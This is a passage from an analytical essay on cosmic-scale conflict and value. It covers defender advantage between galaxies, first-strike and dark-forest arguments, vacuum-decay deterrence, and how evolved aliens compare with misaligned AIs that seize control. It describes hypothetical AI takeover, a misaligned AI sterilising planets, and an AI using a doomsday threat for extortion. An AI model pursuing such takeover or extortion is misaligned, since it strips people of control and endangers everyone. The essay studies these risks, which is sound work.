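The defender's advantage also shrinks over shorter distances. Two factions 100 light years apart would aim using information 200 years old, instead of five million. A habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be anywhere in a disc with a radius about 42 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. That area is about 600 million times smaller than the one to be searched in the war with Andromeda. Millidge still gives the defender a small advantage at this range. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at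 others. Everything in Earth orbit is within easy reach of lasers, missiles and debris, while someone on Mars would have months to dodge a missile. He thinks neighbouring stars might become easy to attack again as travel improves, and that defenders have the advantage at the largest scales because everything there is moving apart.

If the AI split into factions while it was still spreading through the Milky Way, the factions might fight each other, even though nobody would fight across the gap to another galaxy.

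Some attackers might not care how many resources a war used up. Millidge's example is an attacker that hates its neighbour and is willing to bombard it for ever. Sandberg suggests a more principled attacker, a civilisation that only wants to reduce suffering and believes its neighbour is causing a lot of it. Wiblin replies that everyone would see a war on this scale and other powers might join in, and that an attacker with a specific complaint could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by trading.

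The most serious objection for an ordinary, profit-seeking power is that the most efficient structures may be easy to attack. A swarm of solar collectors has to stay near its star, and a very large computer has to be compact because its parts would otherwise spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another. Greenblatt considers this a major counterargument, and Millidge accepts that spreading out takes energy and makes large minds slower. If a compact galaxy could produce 100 units of whatever its owner wanted and a dispersed one only 60, the owner would lose 40 units by dispersing to guard against war, even if nobody attacked. The border would probably still hold, but the owner might be tempted to stay compact and hope for peace, which would make a surprise attack worthwhile again.

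A civilisation that spreads out can still be detected because, according to the critique, dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. This heat is of little use for aiming a distant laser, since it shows where a habitat used to be, but an approaching projectile could use it to find its target.

Millidge leaves out hacking and propaganda, which could travel at light speed and use almost no energy. He expects defenders to win against these too, partly because encryption has so far favoured them. This argument is weaker than the one about projectiles, and a single successful hack could remove the protection that the distance between galaxies gives defenders.

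### The case for striking first

Two older arguments imply a much more violent universe. The first, from the pseudonymous writer Gwern's essay *Colder Wars*, compares space war to the early Cold War, when some people in the United States wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. A first strike was tempting because missiles could come from anywhere, do enormous damage, get past any defence and arrive with little notice. Gwern argues that all four conditions are even worse in space. An attacker could push asteroids towards a planet from the outer solar system, or launch something from another star at a large fraction of the speed of light.

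The threat of retaliation eventually made a nuclear first strike unattractive, but Gwern doubts that such a threat would work in space, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by the isotopes in its fallout, but if a planet were hit by a comet from its own outer solar system, they would learn only where the comet came from. An attacker could even steal an asteroid from one neighbour and throw it at another.

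Gwern's essay is about planets, which can't dodge, but even their defence depends a lot on how early they see the incoming object. A push of 20 centimetres per second a year before impact is enough to make it miss a planet the size of Earth, while an hour before impact it takes almost two kilometres per second. Gwern is right that blowing up a billion tonnes of ice at the last minute leaves a billion tonnes of ice on the same course. But the heaviest weapons are hard to launch. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton, which Gwern mentions, to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years. Gwern accepts that planets with good telescopes and large lasers would beat a fleet of ships, but isn't sure whether they would beat an armed asteroid.

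It is also easier to identify the attacker in a war between galaxies. A laser beam points back to the galaxy it came from, and only a limited number of powers could have launched a long bombardment. A projectile could take a detour to hide its origin, so some doubt would remain. But a dispersed civilisation would survive long enough to investigate.

The dark forest argument gives a different reason to shoot. It is named after a novel by Cixin Liu in which civilisations are like hunters creeping through a forest at night, who shoot anyone they find. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) sets out its two premises, that no civilisation can be sure another is peaceful and that a weak civilisation could suddenly develop superior technology. So it seems safest to hide, and to destroy anyone you discover before they can become dangerous.

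Naudé presents this as a game in which Earth can stay silent or broadcast a signal. Aliens who hear a signal can reply, keep quiet or strike. Replying and keeping quiet gain them nothing, while striking removes a possible future threat, so they strike. Earth expects this, so it stays silent.

The conclusion follows from the numbers in the game, under which a strike uses no resources, always succeeds and leaves nobody to retaliate. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the aliens would gain 10 by removing the threat and lose 1,000 if the victims retaliated. A strike is then a mistake if the chance that the victims can retaliate is more than 1%. Naudé admits that a strike might reveal the attacker's position but leaves this out of the game. Two expanding powers that meet at a border also can't realistically hide, since each has probably been rebuilding whole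 galaxies in view of the other.

The argument is stronger against young civilisations, though distance gives even them some protection. If aliens D light years away see a civilisation's first signs of technology and fire a laser at once, the beam arrives 2D years after those signs appeared. Wiblin thinks humans could almost certainly have backups in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years. If so, aliens who waited for evidence of technology could kill everyone only if they were within 500 light years. They could avoid this limit by shooting at every planet with life on it, though nobody seems to have done this to Earth. A misaligned AI that did so could sterilise planets far beyond its border using few of its resources.

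Naudé concludes that humanity should speed up AI development as a precaution against hostile alien AIs. That seems unwise if haste makes a misaligned AI on Earth more likely, because we would face that AI before any alien one.

### Destruction that wins no territory

A power that can't capture a galaxy might still ruin it. Greenblatt treats this separately from his 80% estimate because the attacker would gain no resources. He mentions setting off supernovae and collapsing stars into black holes, but the most extreme possibility is vacuum decay.

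Physicists call space in its emptiest possible state the vacuum. It may be only temporarily stable, like a ball resting in a small hollow halfway down a hill. If something knocked one tiny region into a lower-energy state, the change would spread outwards as a bubble at the speed of light. The laws of physics inside the bubble would be different, and matter as we know it would be torn apart. Nobody outside could see the bubble coming or stop it. Calculations suggest that this is extremely unlikely to happen by itself for a very long time, but an advanced civilisation might be able to trigger it by concentrating enough energy in a small space.

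Greenblatt estimates a roughly 40% chance that anyone in our universe could do this, based on the views of the best-informed people he has heard from. If that is independent of his 80% chance that borders hold, there is a 48% chance that they hold and nobody can destroy everything behind them.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, guesses that vacuum decay is 50% likely to be possible and argues that settling more stars makes it more dangerous. Spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters, but if any settlement can destroy all of them, each new one adds to the risk. If each of 100 billion settled star systems has a one in a trillion chance of causing such a disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% per century. If the chance for each system is a million times smaller, the total risk is negligible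 in any one century but still reaches 63% after a billion years.

The sum works only if the settlements behave independently and the risk never falls to zero. In a sequel, Stone points out that star systems running the same program would nearly all do the same thing, so the chance of disaster would be close to either 0 or 1. A misaligned AI that copied itself exactly might count as a single actor, however many galaxies it held. A paperclip maximiser would have a strong reason to prevent vacuum decay, which would destroy its paperclips.

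Its neighbours would still be independent of it. If 290,000 of them were within reach, and each had a one in a million chance of ever triggering vacuum decay, there would be a 25% chance that at least one did. Stone concludes that if aliens exist, no galactic civilisation will last for billions of years.

This goes too far, partly because the bubbles would take so long to arrive. A bubble starting now in the more distant half of the reachable galaxies would take at least 30 billion years to get here, and anyone living here would have time to use up every star like the Sun first. Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem" because no bubble could spread past its own event horizon, although that could still cover 20 billion galaxies. Probes flying apart at nearly light speed would be safe once they were beyond a bubble's horizon. One reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the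 long-term future* suggests that they would be safe for ever, but their speed alone wouldn't protect them because the bubble would travel slightly faster.

Another reply to Stone argues that most of the other disasters on his list either depend on shaky physics or can be defended against. For example, defenders could destroy hostile self-replicating probes. Stone partly agrees in his sequel, unless the probes have been multiplying in empty space. He originally claimed that attackers would win wars between star systems, because weapons that destroy a country in an hour already exist and no comparable defence does. He now expects physics to favour the defender, though he thinks the size of the advantage is hard to estimate. He also puts the probability that any of these galaxy-destroying risks is real at anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

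### Whether a doomsday weapon would help or prevent a deal

If each side could trigger vacuum decay, neither could safely try to conquer the other, which might make borders more secure. Stone allows that civilisations might develop this kind of mutual deterrence. The same threat could also let a neighbour influence what the AI does within its own territory.

Suppose a neighbour values its own galaxies at 100 and the suffering in the AI's region at −120. The total is −20, so the neighbour would rather end the universe than leave things as they are, and it could do so. The AI would then lose everything, so it should be willing to remove some of the suffering. Reducing the suffering from −120 to −90 would raise the neighbour's total to 10 and give it a reason to keep the universe going. The neighbour could demand this reduction even if it had no hope of invading.

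The AI could use the same weapon for extortion, but it would lose all its paperclips if it carried out the threat. The threat would therefore be credible only if the AI had somehow committed itself in advance. Deterrence would be weaker against a power that used up its resources quickly, since it would soon have little left to lose.

Deterrence gives both sides a reason to stop anyone else from getting the weapon. Taking a young civilisation's planets may not be worth the energy, but removing a future threat to every galaxy could be. The dark forest argument would then apply again to species too young to retaliate, even if the mature powers were at peace. The mature powers might also agree to monitor one another for dangerous experiments, although Stone notes that species with no shared history would find such an agreement hard to negotiate and enforce.

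A deal also requires everyone with the weapon to want something that others can provide. Stone thinks the most likely reason for setting off such a disaster is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. Someone with that motive might settle for reducing suffering, as in the example, or might insist on ending it entirely. The AI would have nothing to offer a power that wanted the universe empty, and a deal can't stop someone from setting off the disaster by accident.

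## What alien civilisations and misaligned AIs would be worth

A border stops a misaligned AI from taking its neighbour's galaxies, but this preserves value only if the neighbour uses them better than the AI would have. If the neighbour is itself an AI that killed its makers, the galaxies on both sides may be worthless.

### Soares's ranking

Soares ranks four kinds of future from best to worst. The best follows humanity's ideal values, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wished they were. Next is a future in which humans never build superintelligence, then one in which a random alien species gets whatever it would ideally want, and last, one run by a misaligned AI. He has a vague intuition that value falls by a large factor at each step, and guesses that this holds even if one excludes alien sadists and aliens who want only something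 like paperclips.

Soares ranks aliens above AIs because evolution made them. He thinks humans came to care about strangers because their ancestors depended on people outside the family, couldn't calculate exactly what they would gain from each favour, and changed too fast for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Some other species may have had a similar history, whereas AI training looks nothing like it. But he thinks it quite possible that aliens and humans share almost no values. Sharing some could even make things worse, since a species that can suffer and be cruel could fill its space with horrors, while space filled with tiny metal squiggles would merely be worthless. He expects both the best and the worst futures to come mostly from conscious aliens, though he thinks the bad cases are fairly rare.

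Soares puts the probability that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few, at 25% to 33%. He adds that there is perhaps a one in four chance that his thinking about this contains a huge mistake, in which case he doesn't know what to believe. If we assume a probability of 50% in that case, the overall probability rises to between 31% and 38%.

He sees some value even in an unconscious species. He guesses that the most common kind of alien has no inner experience but does have a long history, a strange culture and complicated minds, and that people would on reflection prefer a universe with such creatures to an empty one. But much of the value he sees in aliens comes from humans meeting them, so if humanity dies out, the aliens who take its place are worth less than they would have been as neighbours.

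His guess that a third of advanced species lose to their own AI rests on little more than a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". Some species may be smarter than humans or better at cooperating, and a hive mind wouldn't need to race against itself. He would have guessed lower if humans, the one advanced species we know about, didn't seem so self-destructive. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives humans who never build superintelligence a 50% chance of losing to evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing to an AI that aliens built, which implies that AIs run about 38% of the powers that would defeat us. He calls these numbers off the cuff, so 38% is close enough to a third.

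### What failed alignment elsewhere does to the comparison

If a third of rivals are worthless AIs and the rest are worth as much as humans who avoided disaster, the average rival is worth two thirds as much as those humans. If rivals would fill 70% of the region after human extinction, extinction would lose 53% of the value, compared with 30% if no rivals were worthless AIs. A takeover by a worthless AI would then be about 1.9 times as bad as extinction, instead of 3.3 times.

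This assumes that AIs hold a third of the territory because they defeated a third of the species, but the two shares could differ. Suppose nine in ten of these AIs expand, but only half of the species that keep control do. AIs would then make up 47% of expanding powers, the average rival would be worth 0.53, and the factor would fall to 1.6. If AIs usually broke down or stayed at home instead, they would hold less than a third of the territory and the factor would rise.

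Valuing the surviving species as highly as humans is also generous by Soares's own standards. He thinks a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one with an aligned superintelligence, and that alien control would be orders of magnitude worse than that. Even if each drop is only a factor of ten, evolved aliens are worth 1% of a good human future. Extinction then loses 99.5% of the value, and an AI takeover is hardly any worse. So although Soares expects aliens to fill the rest of the universe, he has little reason to think their taking over Earth's region would make up for losing humanity.

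### Whether evolved aliens would do as well as humans

Riché's similarity hypothesis implies a much higher figure, because it treats humanity as typical until someone shows otherwise. Someone would have to show that humans are unusual among species that reach space, and that the difference still affects what their descendants do billions of years later. Riché thinks we know far too little to show the second, since nobody can say which traits of a species end up in the goals of its superintelligence.

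*The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues more concretely that the people who shape an expanding civilisation are the winners of a long series of races. Life based on carbon and water probably gets to space before other kinds. It needs a planet large enough to keep its atmosphere and plate tectonics, but not so large that the air blocks the light or gravity keeps animals small. One intelligent species then spreads over the planet before a second can evolve. Within that species, places with good farmland, energy and trade routes gain power first, then countries that reward science and commerce, then companies that can pay for enormous amounts of computing. By the end, somewhere between ten and 10,000 people have most of the influence over the first superintelligences. Each race reduces the variety of possible winners, and species that can't cooperate may destroy themselves before they finish.

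Riché also points to pressures that any society would face, which might lead different societies to similar morals. Natural selection favours helping relatives and those who help in return, large projects need some way of dealing with members who don't contribute, and anyone who delegates work has a reason to value honesty.

The essay doesn't review the arguments against this, two of which seem important. First, most of the pressures act on how a society gets things done, so two species could both have markets, laboratories and reliable treaties and still disagree completely about what a galaxy should be used for. Second, the pressures act on the makers of an AI, so they give little reason to expect an AI that escaped its makers to share their morals.

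Riché's hypothesis also compares alien civilisations with the average civilisation that might expand from Earth, including one run by a misaligned AI, whereas the calculation above needs a comparison with humans who solved alignment. The average alien civilisation could easily match the Earth average and still fall well short of those humans.

One reason to expect less from aliens is that humans may be unusually compassionate. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation, because they seem far more compassionate than the average animal. He grants that part of this compassion comes from parental care and trade, which any technological species might share. In a later passage, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, he says bonobos might have built a kinder civilisation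 than ours, but chimpanzees or killer whales probably wouldn't have. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space would have to be fairly peaceful. Tomasik replied that such a species could also keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through its members' fierce loyalty only to their own group.

In their Effective Altruism essay on extinction risk, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz base their argument on our values rather than the aliens' character. What people would want after long reflection probably depends partly on human culture and brain structure, so humanity's descendants are more likely than aliens to want the same things. Several readers of a draft objected that their own considered values wouldn't depend on anything specifically human, and the argument has much less force for them.

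Anthony DiGiovanni, whom *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* also quotes, doubts that any argument about this will be robust, because we have only one civilisation to study. Humans have gradually extended their moral concern from the tribe to other people and partly to animals. They have also committed genocides, built factory farms at an ever faster rate, and shown more planned aggression than other primates. Concern for strangers may be an accident of a few cultures, in which case many aliens would lack it, or it may follow from economic conditions that most civilisations go through. DiGiovanni adds that aliens with values unrelated to ours would create less of both what we love and what we hate.

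These doubts seem right, so a value of 1 for evolved aliens looks more like an upper limit than a best guess. If we compare aliens with humans who have already succeeded, and judge both by human values, the aliens could be worse in many more ways than they could be better.

### Whether expansion selects for bad values

The civilisations that end up with the most space may not be typical of those that start expanding. The researcher Jim Buhler argues that the fastest expanders will tend to care less about suffering, whether they come from Earth or elsewhere. He imagines two groups competing for the same stars. Both value happiness, but only one cares about suffering. That group has to check that the minds it uses as workers don't suffer, that its goals won't drift into something cruel, and that it won't provoke a terrible war. The other group can expand without these delays. Buhler thinks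 the careful group can't postpone all these checks, because the suffering might begin during the expansion.

If this is right, it supports the similarity hypothesis, but for a rather depressing reason. Human and alien expanders would be alike because competition had removed the same scruples from both.

Buhler's effect is probably much stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations. Suppose a civilisation spends a million years working out how to expand humanely, while neighbours 500 million light years away set out at once at close to light speed. The careful civilisation's borders end up half a million light years closer to home, which reduces the volume of its region by about 0.6%. But if two factions share a planet, a delay of a few years could let the careless one launch first and take nearly everything.

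In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a more extreme competitor, a "locust", that wants only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser needs galaxies for paperclips, so it and a kinder civilisation could agree not to waste them on a race. A locust has no interest in such an agreement because it has no other use for the galaxies.

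Carlsmith uses locusts to question the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's idea that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and so needn't fall behind. Copying locusts would mean burning the resources one hoped to use. The only remedy he sees is to stop such competitors from arising or growing, which might need a frightening amount of central control and wouldn't stop locusts from another planet. But he isn't sure that a universe of locusts would be worthless, because they would still need spaceships and very capable minds, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious.

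Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, had answered much of this worry in 2012. He imagined locusts competing with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the stars with people leading happy, interesting lives. The Eudaimonians can send the same probes at almost the same speed and wait until the race is over to create the happy lives. Any probe has to carry an AI, star charts and a vast library of technology anyway. An instruction to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. After the locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the usual distance between stars.

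In an endless universe, even that difference in speed would matter eventually, because the faster side would surround the slower one. Shulman points out that the expansion of space would end the race long before then. Burning galaxies for speed also helps only while there is unclaimed space, so the Eudaimonians could do it at the frontier and stop as the universe filled up. Waiting billions of years for the reward takes self-control, but programming a probe to wait should be easier than getting a person to do so.

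Carlsmith's 1% speed advantage is much bigger than Shulman's trillionth, but even 1% does limited damage when rivals are close. If locusts 500 million light years away on every side travelled 1% faster than the Eudaimonians, the borders would be about 249 million light years from the Eudaimonians' home instead of 250 million, and the Eudaimonians would lose about 1.5% of their region. If there were only two powers in the affectable universe, the faster one would have room to pull ahead and would end up with about 60% of it. A civilisation that already travels at 99% of light speed can't do much worse than this, since nobody can be more than about 1% faster.

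So selection for speed looks fairly weak, as long as borders between civilisations hold. If they don't, a locust that enjoys building weapons could force everyone else to use their galaxies for defence. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence wins. One of Buhler's readers noted that selection could also favour the opposite values, if those who hate suffering most triggered vacuum decay.

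### What the AI from Earth might be worth

The estimates for misaligned AIs vary at least as much, partly because "misaligned" covers so many cases. Bensinger uses it for any AI that permanently takes control and doesn't do exactly what people wanted. The result could be a paradise that falls slightly short of what people wanted, or a galaxy filled with paperclips.

Christiano has asked which unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs he would rather hand the world to than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If forced to guess, he would say that unaligned AIs flourishing in their own way could recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He says that more thought might lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

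Christiano warns against valuing misaligned AIs highly because we picture them as children who will grow up to make strange art. We could just as well picture them as companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. Making the automated PepsiCo conscious wouldn't add much value, because an AI whose experiences matter could still use the galaxies for worthless goals. Christiano doubts that valuable experiences would arise in large amounts as a by-product if nobody was trying to create them.

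Christiano's best example of a good successor is a simulated civilisation rather than an AI in the usual sense. People would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show that civilisation the real world and give it control. They would do so only if tests showed that the simulated people would make the same offer to somebody else. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, each would lose its own planet, but the kind ones would gain others. Christiano calls the scheme completely insane and hopelessly impractical. It still shows that some unaligned minds could be worth about as much as we are, but people would have tested and chosen those minds, which is not true of an AI that seizes power.

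*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that low estimates of that value often come from a stereotype. People picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI's preferences will be alien or random unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to align it. Its evidence for this is a Twitter poll, which is weak, but the objection is fair. An AI that learned a good deal from people might want some of what they want. Someone might still discount its value because it is, say, only 70% likely to be conscious, but it could also be more conscious than a human, or care more about everyone's welfare than most humans do.

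Greenblatt answers that we have to consider the AIs that actually take over. If an AI has seized power, its makers evidently failed to give it values that would have stopped it, which is a bad sign about its other values. He thinks ordinary human control would achieve about two thirds of what he could achieve himself, and AI control roughly a ninth. Leaving trade aside, that makes AI control worth about a sixth of ordinary human control.

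Given this sixth, his view that a takeover is somewhat worse than no expansion from Earth implies a minimum value for aliens. If they would fill 70% of the region, they must be worth at least 24% as much as humans on average. That is a fairly modest requirement, but aliens worth as little as those in Soares's ranking wouldn't meet it.

### Futures worse than empty space

For people whose main concern is suffering, a future controlled by a misaligned AI may be worth less than zero. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that settling space could produce suffering on a cosmic scale, whether humans or a misaligned AI did it, and that people often underestimate this risk because they think only of utopia or extinction.

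Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might cause a lot of suffering. Tomasik points out that it would have to do science, run factories and mines, and design new machines. It might experiment on creatures that can feel, or use vast numbers of worker minds that learn through something like pain. Pain is widespread among animals, which suggests it may be one of the simplest ways to make a mind avoid damage, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder method. Tomasik thinks some paperclip maximisers would cause more suffering than a friendly AI and others less, but he also thinks it about 70% likely that even human expansion would cause more suffering than it prevented.

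The Effective Altruism essay gives a reason to expect the total to stay near zero. Very few of the countless things an AI could want are the exact opposite of what we want, so it is much more likely to be indifferent to us than to pursue our misery. Any suffering would mostly be a side effect, as in factory farming, where people want meat and have no wish to hurt animals. A mind built for work would also produce far less suffering than one built to suffer. Greenblatt likewise expects incidental suffering to be tiny compared with the happiness someone could create on purpose.

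That makes an extremely negative future unlikely, but even a small chance of one could matter. If a typical takeover is worth Greenblatt's ninth, and the worst use of the region is five times as bad as the best is good, a little over a 2% chance of the worst use would cancel the value of all the typical cases. The person who replied to his estimates thinks the expected value is negative, partly because they give some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering.

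Assigning the AI a negative value makes a takeover worse, but it also lowers the value of the rivals if some of them are AIs of the same kind. The figures below use the earlier assumptions that rivals would fill 70% of the region, that AIs run a third of them, and that the rest are as good as humans.

| Value of an AI, from Earth or elsewhere | Average value of rivals | Loss from extinction | Loss from AI takeover | Takeover compared with extinction |
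|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 48% | 75% | 1.6 times as bad |
| 0 | 0.67 | 53% | 100% | 1.9 times as bad |
| −0.1 | 0.63 | 56% | 110% | 2.0 times as bad |
| −1 | 0.33 | 77% | 200% | 2.6 times as bad |
| −5 | −1 | 170% | 600% | 3.5 times as bad |

The first row uses Christiano's 25%. A value of −0.1 would fit an AI that spent a tenth of its resources on workers who suffered as intensely as people in a good future would enjoy themselves. A value of −5 would require an AI that devoted its whole region to producing misery. The factor in the last column rises slowly because bad AIs elsewhere would make the alternative worse too. If an AI is worth less than −2, the average rival has negative value, and it would be better for the region to stay empty after human extinction than for rivals to fill it.

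This table takes a good human future as its unit, so it can't be used by someone who doubts that even human expansion would be good. Tomasik made a separate calculation for such people, counting only suffering. Suppose humans would cause half as much suffering as random aliens. If human values were sure to prevail, it would be better for Earth to settle space whenever the chance that aliens would otherwise do so was above 50%. If there is an even chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition would replace those values with ones as bad as the aliens', the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik found it hard to be that confident that aliens would settle space. If one replaces his probability with the share of space that rivals would fill, Riché's 84% is above the 75% threshold and Finnveden's 64% is below it. If a rogue AI caused five times as much suffering as ordinary aliens, and aliens lost control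 of their AIs as often as humans do, the threshold would be about 92%.

If an AI is worth −1, every galaxy it fails to reach is a gain, even if nobody else ever uses it. Riché's suggestion of training early AIs to stay at home would then be worth pursuing even in a universe with no aliens. A neighbour that made only paperclips, without causing suffering, would also be worth having, because its border would keep a crueller AI out.
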